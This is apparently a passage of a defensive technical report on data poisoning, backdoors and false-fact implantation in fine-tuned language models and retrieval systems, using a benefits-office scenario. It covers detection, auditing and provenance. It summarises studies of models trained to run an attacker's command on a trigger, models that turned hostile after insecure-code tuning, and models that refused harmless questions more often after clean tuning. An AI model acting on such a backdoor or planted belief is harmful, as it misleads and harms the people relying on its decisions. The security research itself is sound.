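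The insider's trigger also differs from the one in the experiments, because honest cases may mention the same firm. Those cases contradict the altered ones, so a larger set could help if it added many of them. But a larger set can also add more bad records. If one closed case in a thousand has a wrong outcome, the smaller set contains 40 such cases and the larger one 400.

### Triggers in ordinary casework

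A trigger can be a kind of task instead of a strange phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The models learned from the poisoned examples to insert a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever they wrote a particular kind of text, such as a poem.

The models did this 39% of the time on average across the main tests. Under the conditions most favourable to the attacker, 11 of the 12 models did it more than 70% of the time. The inserted words appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard tests hardly changed. Larger models were not consistently safer.

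Ten examples is fewer than Souly and colleagues needed, but the training software went through the training set as many as six times, so the models trained on each poisoned example repeatedly. The attack's success rate fell from 34% for 100-word texts to 12% for 1,000-word texts. A stray name also fits much more easily into a poem or story than into a decision letter. Still, if a benefits office tuned one model for many kinds of letter, the problem could appear in only one kind.

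For *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small models to sort invented security alerts into benign and malicious. They added 100 malicious alerts from one named user, all labelled benign, to a training set of 1,000. In the test, both models classified every malicious alert from that user as benign. The models scored 82.7% on ordinary alerts, compared with about 18% before fine-tuning, so a security team that compared only these two scores would see a large improvement.

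The poisoned models may have simply called every alert benign, rather than learned a hidden backdoor. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that did this would score about as well as they did. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%, and one of the untuned models scored 17.3%. The two figures add up to 100%, as one would expect if the poisoned models called every alert benign and the untuned model called every alert malicious. A separate figure for malicious alerts from other users would settle the matter, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't give one. The wrong labels clearly did harm, since models tuned on clean data scored 96% and 86%, but the experiment is weak evidence that the harm was limited to one name.

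### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage can undo what the model learned in an earlier one. The results of two papers from 2026 seem to conflict.

Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the question-and-answer stage of training. Their training set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. They then trained the model on clean preference pairs, using either DPO or a reward model, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

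Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data instead and used clean data in all later stages. Their agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and the poisoned data taught them to run an attacker's program when they met a trigger. In the strongest case, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after question-and-answer training, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing command-line tasks correctly.

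| | Sanderson and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned stage | Question-and-answer training | Pretraining |
| Amount of poison | Up to about 180 examples | Roughly 500,000 documents (0.1% of the text) |
| Backdoor behaviour | Complying with harmful requests | Running an attacker's program |
| Size of models | 1.7 to 8 billion weights | 0.6 to 4 billion weights |
| What counts as success | A harmful answer to a prompt | At least one hit in 32 tries at a prompt |
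| Success after clean training | Near zero | 92.7% in the strongest case |

Both teams took their preference pairs from the same public collection, which favours harmless answers. Those pairs train directly against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but they have little to do with which command an agent should type. Clean training may therefore remove a backdoor mainly when it covers the behaviour the backdoor triggers, though neither team tested this directly.

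The form of the poisoned text also made a large difference. Hu and colleagues compared example conversations, in which a model responds to the trigger, with ordinary prose that describes the response as a fact. At the end of training, 92.7% of prompts produced the attacker's command in models poisoned with the prose, compared with 3.2% in those poisoned with the conversations. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned their model with examples of the behaviour, the form whose effect mostly wore off in Hu's study as well. Hu's team suggests that later training overwrites a learned response more easily than a belief about what the trigger means.

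The 92.7% also needs careful reading, because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produces the command. If every prompt had the same chance p on each try, then:

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, so p ≈ 0.08

Some prompts are probably more vulnerable than others, which would make the average for a single try higher than 8%. Counting any hit makes sense for an agent that many people use all day, since the attacker needs only one. But the resulting figure isn't comparable with a success rate for single answers.

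The strongest case used a naturally occurring trigger, a file path containing a company's name. The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the largest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, larger models were also more vulnerable, and the rate reached 10.5% in the largest.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare string. The success rate fell to 1.4%, though this result comes from a single training run. Those 2,500 documents are still ten times the 250 that produced gibberish in the earlier pretraining experiments. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend on the attacker's goal and on how much training the backdoor must survive, though it may not depend much on the size of the collection.

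Clean preference training may also deactivate a backdoor without erasing it, as Sanderson and colleagues concluded from their experiments. When they poisoned only the question-and-answer examples, the backdoor disappeared after training with a clean reward model. When they poisoned 5% of the preference pairs and nothing else, it hardly appeared. When they did both with the same trigger, it worked in most of the larger models. An agency that tests each dataset separately could miss such an attack, although it would require one attacker with access to both datasets, or two who agreed on a trigger.

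A benefits office that buys a finished model and fine-tunes it on closed cases will often do no further training. No later stage then weakens what the model learned from those cases, so the 90% figure from before clean training is the more relevant of Sanderson's results. The office also inherits any backdoor that survived the vendor's training, and it can't find that backdoor by inspecting its own case files.

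### False facts learned from documents

Fine-tuning can teach a model a false fact that it repeats without a trigger in the prompt. Researchers study this by having a language model write many documents that all treat the same falsehood as true, then fine-tuning another model on them as raw text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact.

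The paper compared the fine-tuned models with models that received the false fact in the prompt, much as a RAG system supplies a passage. A user who argued over several turns could more easily get the prompted models to drop the fact, even after those models had been specially trained to accept such facts. A caseworker who doubts a wrong savings limit may therefore have more trouble getting a fine-tuned model to correct it than getting the same correction from a model that retrieved the figure from a planted passage.

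The researchers chose to use 10,000 documents, which is not the minimum needed, and all of them were about one fact. One false memo among an agency's records would influence a model much less. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined which features of the documents matter. The researchers had Claude rewrite them, replacing invented institutions with respected ones in some versions and removing every sign of authority in others. These changes mattered much less than whether the documents agreed with each other and clearly supported the false fact. Putting technical passages into everyday language did weaken the effect somewhat.

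Outdated facts may be the most consistent false information in an office's files. Suppose the savings limit was $5,000 until last year and is now $6,000. Thousands of closed cases give the old limit, which was correct at the time, and they are more consistent than forged records are likely to be. A model trained on the office's files could learn the $5,000 limit more firmly than the $6,000 limit, which appears only in a few months of newer cases.

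Clean data may do more against false facts than against backdoors, because genuine records about the savings limit directly contradict a false limit, whereas clean examples don't normally contain an attacker's trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models trained on false documents about subjects such as a drug approval and a vote in Kansas. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, made the models' internal states less biased towards the false information. This is an indirect measure, so a model might still repeat the falsehood.

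### Broad changes without an attacker

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentions. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call one form of this "safety alignment drift" and distinguish it from backdoors because it needs no trigger. The model may refuse fewer harmful requests or more harmless ones. In their own tests, training on entirely benign examples sometimes weakened a model's safety training.

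Souly and colleagues measured the opposite change when they fine-tuned one of their Llama models on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. Its refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 6% to 29%. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it had trouble replying with the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Each test had only 100 questions, but these are large changes for clean data to cause. A caseworker with a legitimate question about fraud could get the same kind of refusal.

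Flawed training data can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in some conversations that had nothing to do with programming, though the examples contained no such statements. The broader effect went away when the team changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a class, which suggests that the model had learned from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from the flaws.

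Closed benefit cases contain flawed answers too, including refusals that a tribunal later overturned. These answers are much less uniform than Betley's examples, and most came from officials who were trying to apply the rules. It isn't known whether training on enough of them would make a model harsher or less honest in other work, or would only teach it to repeat the same mistakes.

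## Auditing the data, testing the tuned model and removing bad records

The benefits office can have people review its closed cases before it trains a model on them. It seldom has the resources to have them read every case, so they would read a random sample, and their chance of finding a bad record depends on how many bad records there are.

### How many records to review

Suppose a set of N records contains k bad ones, and reviewers read n records chosen at random. Each bad record stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing all of them is about:

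P(miss all) ≈ (1 − n/N)^k

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Souly and colleagues needed 250 bad documents to make models of several sizes produce gibberish. If a set of one million records contains 250 bad ones, reviewers have to read about 12,000 randomly chosen records for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5 are bad, they have to read about 450,000.

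The number of bad records an attacker needs hardly rises with the size of the training set, but the number of records reviewers must read rises in proportion to it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 30 altered cases, reviewers would have to read about 3,800 randomly chosen cases out of 40,000, or 38,000 out of 400,000. At ten minutes a case, that is about 630 hours for the smaller set and 6,300 for the larger, which is more than three years of one person's working time.

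Finding no bad records in a sample is weak evidence that the whole set is clean. If reviewers read 1,000 of 40,000 cases and find nothing wrong, the set could still contain up to about 118 bad ones (at 95% confidence). Based on the fine-tuning formula from Souly's experiments, 30 bad records would probably be enough to create a backdoor.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad record they read. If they recognise only a share d, the chance of missing all of them becomes (1 − d × n/N)^k. With d at 20%, finding at least one of 250 bad records takes about 60,000 reviews instead of 12,000. With 5 bad records, even reading all million records gives only a 67% chance of noticing one (1 − 0.8⁵). A low d is quite plausible for decision letters, because an altered letter can contain genuine facts and an outcome that some official might have reached. A reviewer would have to decide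 the case again to see that the letter is wrong.

A random sample of 12,000 records contains on average only three of the 250 bad ones, so the office has to look for the rest by what those three have in common, such as an editor, a date or an advice firm. For some kinds of records, it can also read every one instead of sampling. Closed cases should rarely change, so any case that someone edited after it closed is worth checking.

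### Automated screening

Software can check every record in several ways. Outlier detection flags records that differ from the rest, such as those whose embeddings lie far from all others or those with text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It would probably have caught most of the 250 documents in Souly's main experiment, since each contained 400 to 900 random tokens. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which stops one record from gaining influence by repetition. An office can also use a language model to rate how suspicious each record looks.

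Fluent, plausible records can pass all of these checks. Hu and colleagues had a model write poisoned documents, including a note about a routine software fix, across 20 domains, with 500 topics per domain and up to 50 styles. A search for near-copies would have found few matches. In the attack that Sun and colleagues tested, one model made up to three attempts at each poisoned answer, another rated how naturally the planted word fitted in, and the procedure kept the most natural attempt. If an office uses a model to review records, an attacker can therefore run the same check first.

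Some attacks become easier to detect as they are made more effective. In Sun's tests, planting a fixed word five times in each poisoned answer instead of once raised the success rate from 26% to 58%, but the repetition also makes the word easier for software to notice.

A screen's value depends on both its catch rate and its false alarms. Suppose a screen catches 90% of bad records and wrongly flags 1% of good ones (these rates are invented). In a million records with 250 bad ones, it would flag 225 bad records and about 10,000 good ones. Reading those takes a little less work than reading the random sample of 12,000, and finds 225 bad records instead of three. But if the bad records are so fluent that the screen flags them no more often than good ones, reading the same number would find only two or three, no better than chance.

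Few studies have measured how often fluent poisoned text is detected in training data. Sun and colleagues left defences to later work. TrojAI, the largest US government programme on backdoors, focused on finished models and did not cover the search for poisoned records. The closest evidence comes from the TRIS tests on retrieved passages, where a word filter worked well at first but caught almost nothing after the attackers reworded their text.

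Unlike researchers who screen text from the web, an agency often holds a separate record of the event a document describes. If a letter in the training set grants a claim and the payment system shows no payment, someone should find out why. The agency can also compare the share of claims granted for each advice firm with the share for similar claimants elsewhere. Neither check depends on how well the attacker writes. Both fail if the insider can also edit the payment records, or if the altered cases are too few to stand out among the firm's honest ones.

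### Why benchmark scores give no reassurance

Developers usually test a tuned model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Poisoning can leave these scores almost unchanged. Across Sun's 12 models and three benchmarks, the poisoned models' scores differed from the originals' by 1.0 percentage point on average, and never by more than 3.4. Hu's largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all later training, the poisoned agents got the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

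Benchmarks can miss poisoning because they seldom contain the trigger. Without the trigger, Hu's poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries. A falling score isn't good evidence of poisoning, because fine-tuning on unpoisoned examples can also lower scores a great deal, as it did in Souly's run.

### Comparing models and using known answers

A more informative test gives the same questions to the tuned model and the untuned one. The office tuned the model to change many of its answers, so it should look hardest at differences in those it didn't intend to change, such as refusals, general advice or letters about another benefit. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that came with the vendor's model, because both models would have it.

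The policy unit can also write test cases with known answers and keep them out of the training data. Matched pairs of claims are especially useful. The two claims have identical facts except for one detail, such as the advice firm, the claimant's town or the office that handled the case. If the model grants one and refuses the other, that detail has affected the decision. These tests can only detect the effect of details that someone thought to vary.

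Testers also have to run the test more than once. Hu's strongest backdoor seems to have worked on roughly 8% of single tries, assuming every prompt was equally vulnerable. At that rate, a tester needs about 36 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

If the office keeps a snapshot (a fixed copy) of its training data each month, it can train a model on each snapshot and compare the models. If the February model refuses a test claim and the March model grants it, the cause is probably among the cases that the office added or changed in between. The difference could also be due to chance, because two training runs on the same kind of data give somewhat different models. In Sun's repeat runs with three different random selections of data, the attack's success rate had a standard deviation of up to 7 points. The office should train on each snapshot several times before drawing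 conclusions from a small difference.

It is hard to narrow the search further by repeatedly halving March's new cases and training a model on each half together with the February data. If 30 altered cases are responsible, each half will contain about 15 of them after the first split. By the formula from Souly's experiments, that would cut the backdoor's success rate from 77% to about 29%, and another split would cut it to 3%, making the effect too weak to follow before the altered records are found. Leaving out one editor's or one office's cases at a time works better, provided the altered cases share a source.

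### How a backdoor scanner works

Scanners look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malware scanning, which looks for harmful code in model files. A backdoored model may contain no such code.

Microsoft's own scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, exploits the tendency of models to memorise their poisoned examples. It works roughly like this:

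1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. A poisoned model often reproduces whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. Software groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. These are the candidates.
3. The scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

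One of the reactions concerns attention, the weights that a transformer gives to other tokens as it processes each one. In poisoned models, the rest of the prompt pays unusually little attention to the trigger, as though the model processed the trigger separately. The scanner therefore calculates, with β as a fixed weight:

attention loss = β × average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens

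A true trigger should give a low value, make the output more predictable, and make it very different from the output without the trigger. The scanner combines these three signs into one score. It doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

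According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because even a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would raise none on 13 clean models about one time in twenty.

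This scanner may work poorly on the triggers an agency is most likely to face. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a meaning (a user's obsession with Harry Potter) rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. The test used short texts and a single setting, so it is stronger evidence against the scanner's premise than against the full scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reconstructed meaning-based triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings. A trigger such as "claims from clients of this firm" combines a name with a meaning, and nobody seems to have measured how well scanners detect that kind of trigger.

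### Reading the weights

Another kind of scanner never runs the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the untuned model from those of the tuned one and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Those raw scores are nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean models give similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean models tuned from the same base:

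z = (score in the suspect model − mean score in the clean models) / standard deviation in the clean models

In the main test, the token with the highest z was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A related test checked whether a model had a backdoor. Its first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, and a version that adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes flagged none of them.

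Attackers who knew the method defeated it completely by changing how they trained the model. This matters a good deal if the office buys a tuned model, but less if the office runs the training itself and the attacker is an insider who can only edit case files. In that case, the office would also have the untuned model and could make clean ones for comparison. Khilar found that five were enough. But the tests used an artificial task and models with well under a billion weights, so the method may not work on the much larger models agencies use.

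Both scanners need the model's weights. An office that fine-tunes through a vendor's online service often doesn't have them, and would have to ask the vendor to run the scan.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which clean reference models exist, and gets much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off a backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach but takes far more computation.

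In one round on language models, the four best teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. Every backdoor in that round worked at least 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely and fell to about 0.5 in the worst case. The drop was smaller in an earlier round on question-answering models, with a median of less than 0.05.

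Weaker backdoors can still serve an attacker. If a backdoor let an advice firm's clients win a third of the claims they should lose, the firm would benefit greatly, and a detector trained on near-perfect backdoors might miss it.

Detectors also flagged some clean models that had picked up accidental shortcuts from their training data, because these shortcuts behaved like backdoors. The benefits office might see this if most claims from one town in its training data happened to have been refused for a good reason. The model could learn to refuse claims from that town, and the office should want to know about it even though nobody planted it.

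Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, so an agency that relies on scanning should use more than one method. TrojAI ended without evaluating reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion weights. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge.

### Watching the model in use

An office can keep checking a model for backdoors after deploying it. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a technique that many systems already use for speed, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor takes over the main model's output, the draft model no longer predicts that output well, and the acceptance rate falls.

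In the main tests, at most 0.3% of triggered questions looked normal by this measure. But the attacks in those tests worked almost every time, and the measure can't detect a backdoor when it doesn't fire. Most false alarms come from short answers to harmless questions, which often have low acceptance rates anyway. The most serious weakness is that the draft model may have learned the same backdoor, in which case the two models agree on the bad output. An office that tunes both models on the same closed cases to make them faster would create this weakness.

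### Removing a bad passage from a retrieval system

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the cause is usually in the passages the model received. If the office logs those passages with every answer, an official can read them and find the false one. Logging only titles or links isn't enough, because someone may have changed the text since.

Software can speed this up when there are many passages or many complaints. RAGForensics starts from an answer that someone already knows to be wrong and has a language model look for the passages behind it. TRACE, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, doesn't need a known wrong answer. It measures how much each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin an answer y:

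influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken for the embedding xᵢ of token i

A token has high influence if a small change to its embedding would change that probability a lot. TRACE collects the most influential tokens from each passage and keeps those that recur across several passages. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring token as the answer, and raises an alert if influential tokens still recur. The remaining tokens often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

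Chen and colleagues compared RAGForensics and TRACE on the PoisonedRAG attack, using three small models. RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% of attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. TRACE detected 95% to 100% and took 1 to 9 seconds. The comparison may favor TRACE because Chen and colleagues built their own version of RAGForensics and set TRACE to be highly sensitive.

At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. If one question in a thousand were under attack, the office would get about 150 false alarms for each attack detected. The false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the same answer, as would often be the case for well-documented rules such as the savings limit. TRACE also depends on repetition. Each question in these tests had five planted passages, and TRACE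 would probably miss a single one. It is therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious answer than for checking every answer.

Once the office has found the false passage, it has to delete the source document as well as the indexed copy, or the next indexing run will bring the passage back. It should also search for notes and summaries that repeat the claim. Then it should rebuild the index and ask the same question again. If the system retrieves only the top five passages, deleting a planted one can bring up a sixth that is also planted, so the office may have to repeat this several times.

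The last step is to find the answers the system gave after retrieving the passage. If the office logged which passages the system retrieved for each answer, it can list those answers and staff can reopen the cases. Otherwise, it would have to guess from dates and topics.

### Retraining instead of unlearning

No log links a fine-tuned model's letter to the training cases that influenced it, and searching the training data for the letter's odd wording may not find them. In one of Sun's tests, the poisoned examples contained only seven distinct years, but the models learned to insert years in general, and 82% of the distinct years they inserted were not in those examples.

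Developers can try to remove the behaviour from the weights without retraining from scratch, often called unlearning. The evidence that this works is mixed. *BackFlush* (2026) reports cutting the success rate of several kinds of backdoor from 95–99% to under 1% while keeping the model's text fluent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites a form of adversarial training that improved removal when the trigger was unknown.

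Other results are much less encouraging. When Khilar restored all the weights in which the scanner had found traces of the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the scanner had found a sign of the backdoor and not its mechanism. In Souly's language-switching experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoors slowly, at rates that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect. Li and colleagues found that defences from one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Researchers have worked on removal for several years, but Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem.

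If the office knows a backdoor's trigger, it can test whether unlearning has removed the backdoor. Otherwise, a model that behaves well after unlearning may still have the backdoor, because the tests may not have included the trigger. A false fact is easier to check for, because the office can ask the model about the savings limit directly, in many different ways.

Retraining the untuned model on the last clean snapshot of the training data is more dependable than training further from the current weights, which would keep whatever the model has already learned. Retraining often takes little computing time. Most of Sun's runs took about half an hour on one high-end chip for roughly 1,000 examples, so at the same pace 40,000 cases would take about 20 hours. Deciding which snapshot is clean takes much longer and depends on having records that show the snapshots haven't changed.

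The choice of training method may limit the harm from any bad records that remain. Sun's attack succeeded 43% of the time with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, but only 5% of the time when the team updated all the weights. Both kinds of model scored about the same on ordinary tests. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, and Souly's results suggest that a higher rate alone makes poisoning easier. An office could try LoRA with a lower rate before it pays for full training.

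### One incident in both systems

Suppose an insider at the benefits office forges a circular stating that savings held in a relative's name don't count towards the limit. The office indexes it on 3 March. The insider also rewrites the letters in 30 closed cases to apply the same rule, and on 10 March the office trains its letter-writing model on those letters. On 14 April an auditor notices that the office approved a claim it should have refused. The figures in this comparison are invented.

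| | Retrieval system | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | The log shows the circular among the five passages behind the answer | The February model refuses a similar test claim and the March model grants it, so staff search the 1,900 cases added or changed in between |
| Removing it | Staff delete the circular and two file notes that repeat it, then rebuild the index overnight | Staff return to the February snapshot, add the newer cases they have checked, and retrain |
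| Checking the repair | They ask the question in several ways and read the passages retrieved | They run all the test cases again, several times each |
| Finding affected work | The log lists 212 answers that drew on the circular | All 6,400 letters drafted since 10 March are suspect |

The office can shorten the last list because it knows what the false rule was. Perhaps 300 of the 6,400 letters concern savings in a relative's name, and staff can start with those. If the altered cases had instead taught the model a hidden trigger that nobody had identified, the office could not narrow the list this way.

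The letters could also affect the next training run. Many of the 6,400 claims have closed since March, and the office would normally add their letters to its training data. Unless it holds these letters back until someone has checked them, the new model will learn the false rule from what the old model wrote, even if the office deletes all 30 cases that the insider changed.

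## What hashes, signatures and provenance records can prove

Before the benefits office retrains its model from the February snapshot, it has to know that nobody has altered the snapshot since February. It can use cryptography to check this easily and with near certainty, provided it prepared for the check in February. The same methods can link an answer to the passages it was based on, and a model to the records it was trained on.

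### From one document to a signed collection

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. If someone changes $6,000 to $60,000 in the manual, the hash changes, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different file with the original hash. An office that kept the original hash can detect the change by hashing the file again and comparing the two.

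A hash is computed from a file's bytes, not from the text people read. Saving a Word file again often changes its hash, even if every word stays the same. A file with hidden text still passes the check if that text was already there when the hash was recorded. The first version of RAGShield, by Patil, strips invisible characters and hidden layers before it hashes the text. It blocks a document if stripping removes more than 20% of it, and flags one that loses more than 5%. Five per cent of a 400-page manual is 20 pages, so one hidden sentence would not get the manual flagged.

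A hash doesn't help against someone who can replace both the file and the stored hash. The author therefore signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In Patil's design the signature is:

σ = Sign(private key, h ‖ s ‖ t)

Here h is the hash, s is the source, t is the time, and ‖ joins them. If any of the three changes, the signature check fails. Patil also gives each document a trust tier, but this signature doesn't cover it. Someone able to edit the metadata could move a public comment into the tier for statutes and the signature would still pass the check, unless the system derives the tier from the source each time. An office should sign the trust tier and any other label it plans to rely on.

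Patil estimates that all this takes about 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, so a million documents would need less than two hours and about 400 MB. The prototype only simulated the signatures, using a code with a single shared key, so anyone able to check a document could also have forged one. Real signatures are fast too, but the test shows little about the harder job of issuing and protecting keys. The NSA guidance also recommends signatures that would withstand a quantum computer. Patil's design uses Ed25519, which would not, and this matters for records an agency keeps for decades.

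The guidance asks the person who makes each revision to sign it, and advises storing updates as new entries in an append-only log. Such a log usually includes the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ hᵢ ‖ author ‖ time ‖ signature)

If someone alters an entry from March, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and correcting that stored hash creates a mismatch with the entry after it. But a person who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from March onwards. To catch this, someone outside that person's control has to hold a copy of a recent hash.

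A Merkle tree combines the hashes of a whole collection into one. With four documents, the office computes:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)
h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

It then signs only the root. To prove that document 3 belongs to the collection, it supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes document 3, combines the result with h₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the outcome with the signed root.

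Each time the collection doubles, the proof grows by one hash. For 1,048,576 documents (2²⁰), the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, plus a note of whether each hash goes on the left or the right. A full list of the hashes would take about 34 MB. Replacing one document changes only the 20 combined hashes above it, so the office can sign a new root after every update.

The 640 bytes prove that a document is in the collection, but they can't rule out a forged circular in the same collection that contradicts it. If the office sorts the tree by document number, it can prove that a particular circular is absent by showing that the documents numbered just before and after it are adjacent in the tree. However the tree is arranged, hashes can't show that the documents agree with one another.

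### From documents to retrieved passages

The model reads extracted passages instead of the signed Word file, so an altered index could mislead it while the manual and its signature stayed intact. The office has to extend the chain by creating a record for each passage that contains:

- the hash of the source document and the passage's position in it
- the version and settings of the parser and of the software that splits the text
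- the hash of the passage's text, including its date, source and tier
- the hash of the embedding model's files
- the hash of the stored embedding

The hashes of these records can form a second Merkle tree. When the search returns five passages, the system checks each one against the signed root before the model reads it. In an index of about a million passages, the five proofs total 3,200 bytes, and checking them takes about a hundred quick hash computations.

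If the office records which version of the parser it used, an auditor can run that version on the signed file and should get exactly the same text. If the office later upgrades to a parser that reads hidden cells, the new passages will differ from the old ones, and the auditor can see from the records that the parser changed.

Embeddings are harder to check this way, because computing the same embedding twice can give slightly different results without any tampering. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. An embedding model adds up many thousands of products in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software version and how many passages the model processes at once.

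An auditor can't recompute an embedding, hash it and expect a match, because a difference in the last digit changes the whole hash. The office should instead hash the stored embedding and sign that hash. The auditor can then check the hash to see whether anyone has changed the stored embedding since the signing. Separately, the auditor can recompute the embedding, which should be very close to the stored one, say with a cosine similarity above 0.999.

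The text still needs its own exact hash. Patil's later measurements showed that a passage with one changed figure would usually pass the similarity test. If the text hash matches, a small error in the embedding can do little more than reorder passages with nearly equal scores. Rounding embeddings to whole numbers removes many of the small differences, but values close to a rounding boundary can still round to different numbers.

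Even an exact match doesn't show that a passage is current. The signature on a circular stays valid after the office withdraws the circular, so an attacker could put it back without forging anything. The system has to check passages against the root of the current index, and it needs a reliable way to identify that root.

### Proving that the search was honest

Checking the returned passages can't reveal what the search left out. A contractor who runs the index could return genuine, signed passages about savings limits but omit the one with the exception for disabled applicants. An auditor with a copy of the index can repeat the search and compare the results. If the contractor keeps the index secret, or the auditor lacks clearance to see it, the contractor could instead provide a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that the search was carried out correctly that reveals nothing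 about the index beyond the results.

In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a search service that publishes a commitment to each snapshot of its index, including a Merkle root, and makes a proof only when someone disputes a result. Making a proof took 0.8 seconds for an index with room for 8,192 entries and 24 seconds for one with room for 65,536. Checking a proof took about a hundredth of a second. A more direct version of the proof took almost nine minutes to make for the larger index.

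*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) proved searches over much larger collections using HNSW, a common method that follows links between similar items. On a 96-core processor, a proof took 0.8 seconds for a million items and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. But each item in those tests had an embedding of only 128 numbers. In a full RAG system with longer text embeddings, the best setting took 13.3 seconds per question. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answer-quality score by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100.

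Proofs for 10,000 questions a day would take about 37 hours of computing at 13.3 seconds each. Making proofs only for disputed answers is more realistic, since 20 of them would take under five minutes. The contractor would then have to keep every old snapshot for as long as someone might dispute an answer.

A search can also have a correct proof and still return poor results. On a test set of a million items, V3DB ranked the true nearest item first only about half the time. An ordinary version of the same index, without proofs, did no better, so the weakness comes from the type of index, which Qiu and colleagues chose to make proofs easier.

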